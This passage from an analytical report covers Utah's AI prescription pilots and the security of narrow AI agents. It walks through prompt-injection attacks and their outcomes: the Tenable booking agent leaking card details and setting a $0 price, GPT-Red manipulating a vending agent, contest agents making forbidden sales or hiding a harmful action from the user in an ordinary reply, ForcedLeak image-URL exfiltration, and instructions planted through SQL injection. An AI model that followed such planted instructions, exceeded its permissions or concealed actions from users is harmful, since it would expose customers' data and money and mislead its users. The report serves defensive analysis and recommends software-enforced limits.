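Doctronic's reports to the state show 2,317 renewal requests from January to September. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the reports, and the radio station KUER published them on 22 October 2026. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the requests, according to Nonalgorithmic's article about the pilot, *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

That is at most about a quarter of the requests. If the system had recommended renewal for 72% of them, it would have made nearly 1,700 such recommendations. The two sets of figures probably count different things. For example, the 72% may cover only requests that reached a decision, while the 2,317 may include patients who dropped out earlier.

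Nonalgorithmic's account of the data does not explain why the AI did not complete the other 1,700 or so requests, so it is unclear how many were cases in which the system stopped out of caution and asked for help. The agreement allows for several possibilities. A patient may have asked for a drug that is not on the list, or the system may have found a conflicting prescription and called in a doctor. Both would be safe failures. But the system may also have been unable to read a blurred photograph, in which case the agreement has it apologise and offer a technical support address, or the patient may have given up during the identity check.

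A patient who gives up may go without medicine. Doctronic and the state both cite an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medication as prescribed. Medical Economics reported that patients the AI turns down can have a free video visit with a doctor. We would need to know how many of the patients with unfinished requests had such a visit, or got their medicine some other way, before counting those requests as safe failures.

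The same data include 13 renewals that reviewers flagged for safety concerns and on which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. We can't calculate a rate without knowing how many renewals they reviewed. Doctronic has reported 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. In November, Nonalgorithmic wrote that the state was only then reviewing the company's figures, using ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor.

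Even if none of 600 renewals caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as one in 200, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Doctors also approved each renewal before it went out for at least the first half of the year, so the record contains little evidence about how the AI would do alone.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, wrote a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. They objected that the state had told them about the system only after it went live. They also argued that renewals are not routine paperwork, because each one requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and check for side effects and new drug interactions. Without that, a patient may stay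 on an outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. It listed the limits on the system's scope and the rules for referring cases to doctors. The state's main reason for letting the pilot continue was that a doctor still reviewed every renewal. The response added that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, and invited the board to examine the data.

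This answered the board's concern about patients in the first phase, but the pilot is designed to gradually end that review. Once it reaches the third phase, most renewals will go out without a doctor's review, and the board's argument about reassessment will fully apply. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

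### Information the system lacks

The disagreement is partly about how much information a renewal decision requires. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) compared the pharmacy records in Surescripts with a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, but it does not reliably show blood test results, blood pressure, a new diagnosis, a pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. Patients may not know about these things or mention them to a chatbot.

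These gaps weaken the rule that the system should stop and call a doctor when it is unsure. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers who wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." For example, a patient's kidneys may be failing while their pharmacy record looks normal and they feel well enough to answer every question reassuringly. The system would then have no reason to refer the case.

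The office replied that pharmacists and doctors often renew prescriptions with no better information than the chatbot has. Pharmacists in most American states can supply an emergency refill from dispensing records alone, and telehealth doctors often treat patients whose earlier records they don't have. In busy clinics, a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at each one. The office accepted that the comparison was incomplete, because a pharmacist talks to the patient in person and a doctor in an emergency department can examine them. It also acknowledged that past records matter most in managing long-term illness, which is what the pilot does.

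It decided against requiring access to a patient's full record, because that would shut out many people without a regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who decline why.

It argued in part that the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. The memorandum itself mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin and counts thyroid tests among the useful information in a full record. Nonalgorithmic notes that patients need blood tests to use levothyroxine safely.

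In the same memorandum, the office recommended tighter rules for several drugs on the list. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat, and other drugs of its type. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, or on clopidogrel, which prevents clots, would have to answer questions about bleeding, recent procedures and other medicines before each renewal. Any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. These patients would also need to see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

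The State of Utah's slides list one drug as removed from the formulary (the list of approved drugs) but don't name it. It is probably flecainide, because the other changes on the slide, to medical records, liability terms and the handling of certain drugs, match the memorandum's proposals.

The reversal shows that a drug list can fail even if the software enforces it perfectly. Clinical experts reviewed the list before launch and removed several drugs, but flecainide passed, so renewing it would have been within the rules. Once doctors objected, the fix was simple, because deleting a drug from the list stops all future renewals of it. Teaching a chatbot to reject every false claim about medicine is still an unsolved problem.

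The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

### Nolla Health's acne pilot

Utah next let an AI system choose a drug for patients who did not already have a prescription for it. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the state approved a pilot in October 2026 in which the company Nolla Health issues initial acne prescriptions. The AI can prescribe only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

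Doctronic's system starts from a drug and dose that a clinician has already chosen, whereas Nolla's has to make more of the medical judgement itself, so the state has limited it to a much narrower list of drugs. A wrong acne cream may irritate someone's skin or fail to work, but it is unlikely to do as much harm as a wrongly renewed heart drug.

The state also applied one lesson from Doctronic to Nolla from the start. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 2026 agreement with Nolla (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*) prohibits terms of service that disclaim or limit the company's legal liability for harm from the AI's outputs. Nolla must submit its terms to the office before the service opens.

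A doctor approves every prescription for Nolla's first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decision afterwards, and after that doctors check a weekly sample. Reviewing 500 patients should expose a common mistake, such as regularly confusing acne with another skin condition, but it can't rule out rare ones. An error that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 has about a 39% chance of occurring at least once among the first 500.

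## Fixed-job agents under attack: a travel-booking demonstration and a public contest

Doctronic says ordinary software limits what its renewal system can order. An agent can have one job and a few tools but no such limits. In December 2025, the security company Tenable built one to test.

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel-booking agent that its researchers built in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets employees make agents without writing code. The agent could create and edit bookings, send customers summaries of their bookings, and answer questions about extras such as spa days from a price list. The bookings were stored in a file on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, along with customers' names and card details. According to SecurityBrief UK, the researchers told the agent to verify a customer's identity before sharing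 any information or changing a booking.

At first the agent refused to list its tools. The researchers then typed a request disguised as new agent instructions, and it described every action it could take. Next they asked for reservations 23 to 25 and received all three, including the credit card details. They had given the agent a "get item" tool, which fetches one record, instead of "get items", expecting this to limit each customer to one booking at a time. But the agent called the tool once for each booking. Finally, they told it to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, and it did so with its editing tool.

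### Limits the database could have enforced

The agent could read every record in the file and edit every field. The identity rule was only an instruction to the model, which a prompt injection could override. No software outside the model checked who was asking before the file returned a record.

To prevent the leak, the company could have customers log in before the chat starts. The software would pass the customer's account number to the database, which would return only the bookings for that account. A stranger who asked for reservations 23 to 25 would then get nothing. The account number has to come from the login, because if the model fills it in, a user could trick the model into entering someone else's. The company could also deny the agent access to the card field, since a booking summary doesn't need a full card number. A mistake in the account filter would then expose people's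 travel plans but not their card numbers.

The free trip depended on a different permission, write access to the price field. The agent needs to update dates and guest numbers, but not prices. If it had lacked that access, the database would have rejected the change to $0, and ordinary software could have calculated the correct price from the dates, the guests and the price list. Tenable recommends limiting updates to particular fields or values, even if that means splitting up the data. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) similarly advises having application code check every tool call against the logged-in user's permissions.

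Some of the isolation designs described earlier made agents much less useful. But these limits on the booking agent would barely affect honest customers, who can book a holiday without another person's card number or the power to set their own price.

The customers were fictitious, and Tenable chose the permissions itself. Tenable also sells products for managing this kind of risk, and its article links to one. The demonstration shows that someone can build an agent this way in Copilot Studio and that a few simple prompts can defeat its written rules, but it doesn't measure how many companies have made the same mistake.

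OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a similar failure in a live agent, Vendy, which comes from the company Andon Labs and runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI attacked Vendy with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find prompt injections. After practising on a close simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

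The system set the same minimum price, fifty cents, for every product, which did little to protect the expensive ones. A minimum based on each item's cost would have prevented most of the loss. The cancellation was the same problem the travel agent had, and software could have blocked it by checking whose order it was.

### The 2025 contest

Tenable tested one agent with a few prompts. In a public contest in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked dozens of agents. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran the contest with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

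The contest had 44 scenarios and $171,800 in prizes. In each scenario, an agent had a role, rules and simulated tools, and participants tried to make it cause a specified harmful result. The agents ran on 22 models from developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking. In some scenarios they messaged the agent directly, and in others they planted text in material it would read. Programs and language models judged the attempts, and participants could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person.

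Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. Every model repeatedly broke its rules under every type of attack in the contest. Measured per session, which can include several attempts, direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%. For forbidden actions, such as deleting data, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. Each published example uses only one of the two kinds of attack, so differences between the scenarios may explain part of the gap.

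Many of the agents had narrow jobs. The table describes four of them and, for each, a software limit that could have replaced or backed up the written rule.

| Agent's job | Result the attacker wanted | Written rule | Possible software limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical clerk | Another patient's records | Look up only the current user | Return only the logged-in user's records |
| Insulin seller | Sale of 1,250 vials at $350 or more each | Charge at most $35 a vial | Reject any sale above $35 |
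| Calendar assistant | Deletion of all the user's events in 2025 | Delete events only on explicit request | Make the user confirm each deletion |
| CV screener | A score of at least 8 out of 10 | Give 1 to any CV that asks for a high score | Cap the score if the listed jobs are too short |

The medical clerk had the same flaw as Tenable's travel agent. Its tool accepted any patient's number, and only a sentence in its instructions prohibited it from entering someone else's.

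One participant told the insulin seller that its vials were ten times as concentrated as usual, which would make $350 a fair price. The agent reported selling 1,250 of them. Zou and colleagues list this as a false positive because an attack counted only if the agent knowingly broke the rules. The agent's ignorance would hardly matter to a hospital that overpaid for ordinary insulin, and a price cap would have blocked the sale either way. A similar trick worked on Doctronic's public chatbot, which also accepted a false claim from a user.

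The CV screener is harder to protect. Its job is to produce a score, so software can't distinguish a deserved 8 from one produced by a hidden instruction. Capping the score based on work experience helps only if the candidate hasn't also invented the experience. As with the banking agent that paid 51 instead of 50, the attack needs only the access the job requires.

The contest shows that giving an agent a short job description and a few tools offers little protection when its limits are only written instructions. The contest did not compare these agents with general assistants, so it can't show which are hijacked more often.

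### Attacks that work on many models

Zou and colleagues also tested whether attacks that had beaten one model worked on others. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the contest, gives a transfer rate of 15% to 50%, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models were the most likely to work on others, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

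Some attacks needed almost no adapting. One template, in which the attacker only had to replace the harmful request, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. An attacker could therefore develop an injection against one company's booking agent and reuse it on another company's refunds agent. This weakens the assumption that the ten narrow agents in the earlier example fail independently, even if they run on models from different vendors.

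Larger and more capable models did not reliably resist attacks better. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o, but its resistance did not improve in proportion. Attacks succeeded at quite different rates against o3-mini and o4-mini, although the two models had similar abilities. More time to reason helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

The researchers turned 4,700 of the attacks into a benchmark. Most of the models they tested broke the rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. Newer models are much more resistant to these attacks. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's results, reports a success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt against Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 18% for Claude Opus 4.6.

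### Hiding the attack from the user

Gray Swan's next contest tested only indirect injection. To succeed, an attack now usually had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and then give the user a reply that revealed nothing about it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text hidden in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise ordinary summary, so the user misses the deadline.

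The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures exclude many harmful actions that the agent revealed in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate. A user who reads the reply might notice some of the revealed actions, but the agent may already have sent money or deleted a file.

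Resistance to attack again depended more on the developer than on the model's general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored about 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak and could easily have arisen by chance.

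The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who gets past the best-defended model can probably use the same attack on the others.

Contest participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, which a real attacker often wouldn't. But automated attackers can be more effective than people. When OpenAI ran GPT-Red on a copy of this contest, it broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

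### Old models and cheap models

A company that builds an agent for one routine job has reason to choose a cheap model and may keep it for years. A general assistant from a large developer is more likely to run on a recent flagship model. The narrow agent could then be easier to hijack, even though it has less to do.

The most recent broad comparison supports this worry. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with Claude Fable 5.1, gives results on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its contests. With 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Claude Opus 5. The chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. Gray Swan ran the tests, but it chose attacks that transfer well between models, so new kinds of attack could produce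 different results.

Age and price have different effects, as these pairs of models show.

| Difference | Test | Older or cheaper model | Newer or more expensive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Dziemian and colleagues, reused contest attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45% | Gemini 3 Pro, 16% |
| Age | OpenAI, fake reasoning in the user's message | GPT-5.1, over 95% | GPT-5.6 Sol, under 10% |
| Price | Dziemian and colleagues, original contest | Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.3% | Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% |
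| Price | Anthropic, attacks on computer use | Claude Sonnet 5, 2.25% | Claude Opus 5, 0.18% |
| Price | TechRepublic, on OpenAI's indirect attacks | GPT-5.6 Luna, 2.94% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.77% |

In both comparisons of an older model with a newer one, the newer model did much better, though each comparison probably overstates the gap. People had designed some of the reused attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red generated. The effect of price is less consistent. The cheaper Claude models did worse in these two tests, but OpenAI's cheapest model did slightly better than its most expensive one.

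Anthropic's coding tests happened to compare an older model with a newer one. When a safety filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, the system passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Gray Swan attacked this arrangement with a program that had trained on the same 40 scenarios, and 56.9% of its attempts succeeded. All the successes came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter may have passed on the most dangerous requests, so the two models may not have faced equally hard tests. Even so, users of an assistant labeled Fable 5.1 were exposed to the older model's weaknesses.

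In the same test, 19.5% of attempts succeeded against the cheaper Sonnet 5 and 90.9% against Opus 5. Some of Opus 5's failures also came through the older model, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the models themselves. For a company on a budget, a cheap current-generation model looks like a better choice than an old flagship.

The safeguards around a model can matter as much as its age. VentureBeat reported that attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Anthropic builds such safeguards into many of its own products. A company that connects the same model to its own booking system may have to supply them itself, which would give the general assistant a further advantage.

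A public booking agent also takes messages from anyone, so an attacker can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figures would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The measured rate rose more slowly, probably because some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

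### Whether the model or the permissions matter more

None of these tests compares a narrow agent on an old model with a general assistant on a new one. But the results make it likely that the narrow agent would be easier to hijack, perhaps dozens of times easier on a single kind of attack. Whether it would also do more harm depends on its permissions.

This example uses a hypothetical travel company with 10,000 bookings to compare the average number that one attack would expose under different arrangements. The hijack rates are illustrative.

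| Model | Chance of a hijack | Bookings the agent can read | Average bookings exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1% | All 10,000 | 100 |
| Old | 50% | All 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Old | 50% | Only the logged-in customer's one | 0.5 |

The old model makes the agent 50 times as dangerous when permissions are loose, but under strict permissions it exposes far less than the current model would with access to everything. If the attacker is the logged-in customer, the figure in the last row falls to zero, because the only booking they can get is their own.

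This works for data that the agent doesn't need. It helps much less with the CV screener, because the permissions that let the screener give a fair score also let it give a manipulated one. An employer that uses an old model for screening to save money gets more manipulated scores, however few tools the agent has.

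## Neglected custom code around narrow agents

When ordinary software enforces an agent's limits, those limits hold only while someone maintains the software. A company that builds an agent for one job also has to maintain a login page, a database, the keys that connect the agent to other services, and the lists of what it may do. If one department ordered the agent two years ago, perhaps nobody still maintains these parts. This risk of neglect is the main argument against bespoke agents.

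In 2025, researchers or thieves exploited neglected software around four narrow systems. Three of them, McHire, Drift and Agentforce, are vendors' products, so they provide only indirect evidence about the argument. The fourth, a database connector that thousands of developers copied, is closer to custom code. Agents written for a single organisation are probably underrepresented in public reports because few outsiders examine them.

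### McHire's forgotten password

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a website where applicants chat with a bot called Olivia. The bot, made by Paradox.ai, collects contact details and shift preferences and gives a personality test. Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined the site for a few hours in June 2025 and described their findings in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (2025).

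They applied for a job and tried to hijack Olivia with a prompt injection. The attack failed, apparently because the bot could only give preset replies. They then noticed a small link for Paradox staff on the restaurant owners' login page. They entered 123456 as both username and password, which logged them in as administrators of a test restaurant.

McHire fetched each application by its number, and the researchers' own test application was numbered around 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, they got another applicant's name, email address and phone number, along with a token for logging in as that person. The site didn't check whether the applicant had applied to their restaurant. Tenable's booking agent lacked a similar check, but the McHire attack didn't involve a model.

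Carroll and Curry say that more than 64 million applicants had their data exposed. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) disputes this, saying that most of the chat records were not tied to a candidate and held no personal information. The researchers downloaded seven records, five of which contained personal details. Paradox says nobody else outside the company used the account.

Paradox acted quickly once it knew. The password stopped working less than two hours after the report, and about 28 hours after it, the company confirmed that it had fixed both flaws. But nobody had logged into the test account since 2019, and years of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, had missed the problem.

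The neglect went beyond one account. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox developer in Vietnam, who had at one point used the same seven-digit password for several large clients' accounts. Paradox said few of the stolen passwords still worked. The company passed two security audits in 2019 but told Krebs that it did not hold its contractors to its own standards at the time.

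Olivia had a narrow job, and the one attack on Olivia failed. The possible damage depended on the database where Paradox kept every conversation. Paradox could have made that database smaller by deleting old applications, but not by giving Olivia fewer tools.

### Drift's stolen keys

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to Salesforce, a service where many companies keep their sales and support records. These connections used OAuth tokens, which let one service access a customer's account on another without the password.

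According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into its GitHub account in March 2025 and downloaded code over the next few months. The intruder then reached Drift's cloud servers and took customers' tokens. Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that thefts followed from 8 to 18 August, when the thieves exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

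The stolen tokens worked without the chatbot, so the thieves did not need to trick it. They could read support cases as well as sales records, and they searched the cases for secrets. A bot that greets potential buyers may have little use for old support cases, so a token without access to them could have protected many customers without making the bot worse at its job.

Narrow permissions did limit the thieves' access to customers' email. They also stole tokens for an optional email integration, but these gave access only to mailboxes that customers had specifically connected to Drift. The thieves got into a very small number of accounts.

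Customers could also have accepted Drift's tokens only from the known set of internet addresses that Drift used. This would have blocked the thieves' connections, which came from other addresses, including through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. But the thieves had been inside Drift's servers and might have found a way to send their requests from there.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Salesforce tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the thefts began and about five months after the first intrusion. Salesloft initially said customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the thieves had also taken email tokens, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

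### Anthropic's sample database connectors

Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Developers call these connectors MCP servers. Anthropic released several example servers, including one that lets an agent use a SQLite database. It labelled the code as a sample not meant for production.

Developers had copied the SQLite connector more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it on 29 May 2025. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* reports that the connector was open to SQL injection because its code inserted incoming text directly into database commands.

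In Trend Micro's example, a company checks new support tickets for malicious text before marking them as open, and its agent reads only open tickets. An attacker submits a ticket whose text ends the database entry early and adds a second one, already marked as open, with instructions for the agent. The agent follows them and emails the customer file to the attacker. The model's only error is following the instructions in this last step. A correctly written connector would have stored the whole message as an ordinary new ticket, and the company would have checked it before the agent could read it.

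Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June. Anthropic replied that an archived demonstration was out of scope, and it planned no patch. The repair takes a few lines of code, but each developer with a copy has to hear about the flaw and make the change. It is unclear how many copies are in use, since people often copy code on GitHub and never run it.

The evidence of continued use is better for Anthropic's sample connector to Postgres, another database. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that this connector was supposed to give agents read-only access. The connector ran each request inside a transaction in which the database would refuse changes. But a request could contain several commands, so an attacker could end the transaction with the first command and delete every table with the next.

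A researcher reported this flaw in November 2024. Datadog reported it again in April 2025 and supplied a patch. Zed Industries, which had its own copy of the connector, released the patch the day it received it. Anthropic fixed its source code on 29 May and archived the project the same day, but never added the fix to the downloadable package. In August, people were still downloading the flawed package about 21,000 times a week.

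Least privilege would have prevented the worst outcome. If the connector logs in with a database account that cannot delete tables, the attacker's command fails even after the transaction ends. Datadog Security Labs warns that this is only a partial defence. An attacker could still set a one-millisecond time limit on the shared connection, making other users' queries fail.

Anthropic did fix a connector it still maintained. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* reports that the company repaired several flaws in its connector for Git, a tool that tracks changes to code, in version 2025.12.18.

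### An expired domain in Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's product for agents that work with a company's customer records. In September 2025 the security firm Noma published an attack on it called ForcedLeak. Willison's *ForcedLeak* describes the attack as a classic case of the lethal trifecta.

The attacker fills in a company's public enquiry form and includes instructions for the agent. When an employee later asks the agent about the enquiry, the agent looks up the email addresses of other potential customers. It then adds an image to its answer and puts those email addresses in the image's URL. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the email addresses to the owner of the URL's domain.

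Salesforce defended against this with an allowlist of domains from which its pages could load content. One domain on the list, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired, and anyone could buy it. Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce products, quotes Noma as saying that stealing the data "would have been impossible" without a way around the list.

The model played a larger part here than in the other incidents, since the attack required it to follow instructions in a stranger's text. But a properly maintained list would have stopped the theft anyway. Utah's drug list had included flecainide from the start, whereas Salesforce's entry was presumably safe when someone added it and became dangerous later, without any change to Salesforce's code. Approval of a domain extends to whoever currently owns it, so someone has to keep checking the owner.

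According to Nudge Security, Noma reported the attack on 28 July and Salesforce fixed the vulnerability on 8 September. The fix took six weeks, far longer than at McHire, but Salesforce had to change how its agents' output worked as well as recover the domain.

### How many connectors have serious flaws

These incidents can't show how common such flaws are, but several surveys have tried to measure this for MCP servers. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran automated scanners on open-source servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the code of most servers in the official public registry. *Hunt Them All* (Oliveira and Fiser, Trend Micro) used AI agents to search for flaws and then checked a sample by hand. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested live servers on the internet.

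| Survey | What it examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Code of 1,899 servers | 7.2% had a general security flaw |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 servers | About 7.6% had a high-severity flaw |
| Oliveira and Fiser | 2,287 suspected flaws | 93 were exploitable |
| *Exposed by Design* | Live servers | 91.8% had no OAuth login |

The 91.8% figure may include servers that are not dangerous, because a server that offers only public information may not need a login. But the same survey found 687 tools that could run commands on the server's machine without any access controls.

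Kraishan's scanner first flagged 11.1% of servers for high-severity problems. He labelled 294 of its findings by hand and reduced the estimate according to how often each type of warning was correct. For example, only 17% of the command injection warnings were correct. Most of the remaining problems came from careless settings, such as accepting connections from any machine or switching off the login.

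Oliveira and Fiser estimate that between 600 and 1,650 of about 19,000 code repositories contain exploitable flaws. They reached their central figure of 770 by multiplying the number of repositories by 4.1%, the share of sampled suspected flaws that were real. But that is not a share of repositories, since a repository can have many suspected flaws or none. Applying the 4.1% to the roughly 15,000 suspected flaws from which they drew the sample gives about 600 real flaws, in an unknown number of repositories.

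They also found signs of AI-written code in 42.6% of the repositories with confirmed flaws, compared with at least 20% of all repositories. This might mean people who generate a connector quickly also skip the security review. But the 20% is a deliberately low estimate based on clues such as emojis in the code, so the true difference may be smaller.

The surveys differ on how common tool poisoning is, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. Hasan and colleagues found it in 5.5% of servers. Kraishan found none, but used a different detector that could recognise only obvious cases.

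### Whether maintenance makes connectors safer

The connectors in Hasan and colleagues' survey appeared to be actively maintained. Developers changed the connectors' code an average of 5.5 times a week, compared with 2.5 for ordinary open-source projects, though they took slightly longer to resolve reported issues (a median of 5.6 days, compared with 4.0). The median project had only two contributors, so losing one person could make a large difference. Two-thirds of the connectors also had serious "code smells", signs that the code will be hard to maintain, such as overly complicated logic.

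Kraishan found no clear link between recent maintenance and fewer serious flaws. Servers whose owners had archived the code had about 50% higher odds of a serious flaw than comparable servers. The registry's oldest records were only 11 months old, and half of the servers had been changed in the previous 16 days or so. Few had gone unmaintained long enough to deteriorate, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that nobody has touched for five years.

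The amount of code mattered more. Projects with about 2.7 times as many files had nearly twice the odds of a serious flaw. This supports the idea that custom code can be safer by leaving things out, although a scanner also has more chances to raise a false alarm in a larger project.

These figures are not direct evidence against narrow agents, because general assistants use the same connectors and usually more of them. Suppose each connector independently has a 7.6% chance of a serious flaw. A narrow agent with two connectors then has about a 15% chance of at least one flawed connector, and a general assistant with twenty has about a 79% chance. Ten narrow agents with two different connectors each would together have the same 79% chance, but a flaw in one connector would not automatically expose what the other nine agents can reach.

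### Abandoned servers and unknown agents

Many connectors disappear soon after someone publishes them. *Exposed by Design* reports that 41.6% of the servers it had confirmed as live were gone about three days later. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) examined six online markets for connectors and found that more than half of the listed projects were invalid or of little value.

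An agent that loses a connector may fail safely because it can no longer use that tool. It becomes dangerous if someone else takes over the abandoned name, as Noma did with the expired domain. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, found listed servers that an attacker could hijack. Some maintainers had also accidentally published their GitHub tokens in a registry, and an attacker could use those to insert malicious instructions into a harmless server.

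An organisation can't close these gaps in an agent it doesn't know it has. Elastic, a software company, received no notice that the Drift thefts had affected it. But it knew that some of its business applications used Drift, so it investigated anyway. It found that one email account had been exposed, but found no effect on its Salesforce data. A company with no list of its agents would have had no reason to look. Paradox didn't keep track of its own test account, even though it had built the whole system.

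Splitting work among many narrow agents means there are more agents to keep track of. Each one needs a named owner, a record of its keys and a date for deciding whether to keep it.

### Permission creep

Even an agent that someone looks after can stop being narrow through permission creep, the gradual addition of tools and access beyond the job the organisation approved it for. Suppose the policy bot from the beginning of this report gets access to a shared inbox to answer emailed questions. A few months later, someone lets it open personnel files to calculate employees' remaining leave, and then lets it send the answers. Each change is reasonable, but the bot now has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and nobody has reviewed the combination.

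Connectors can also give an agent tools it doesn't need. Archestra's *State of MCP, mid-2026 snapshot* (2026) notes that companies want to let an agent read issues on GitHub without letting it delete repositories, but the same connector supplies both tools. If a company can only approve or reject the whole connector, an agent that only needs to read issues can also delete repositories. Archestra has an interest in the problem because it sells software for managing connectors, but the remedy is simply to approve each tool separately.

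A connector may also change after approval. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 40.6% had changed their description or destination at least once while keeping the same identifiers. Most of these changes were rewritten descriptions, which may be harmless. But 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved to a different internet host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but the protocol doesn't notify people who have already installed the servers, and users can't tell a routine move from a takeover.

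These figures don't measure permission creep itself, because the registry doesn't record each server's tools. A connector could add a delete function between versions, and the registry wouldn't show it. Kraishan recommends that registries record tool definitions and that users be required to consent again when a server moves to a new host.

Until then, a company can pin a connector, which means accepting only the exact version and host that it reviewed. Pinning stops unwanted changes but also blocks fixes. A company that had pinned the flawed Postgres connector would have kept the flaw even if Anthropic had released a fixed package. Someone still has to read about new flaws, review each update and decide whether to install it.

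### What central control fixes and concentrates

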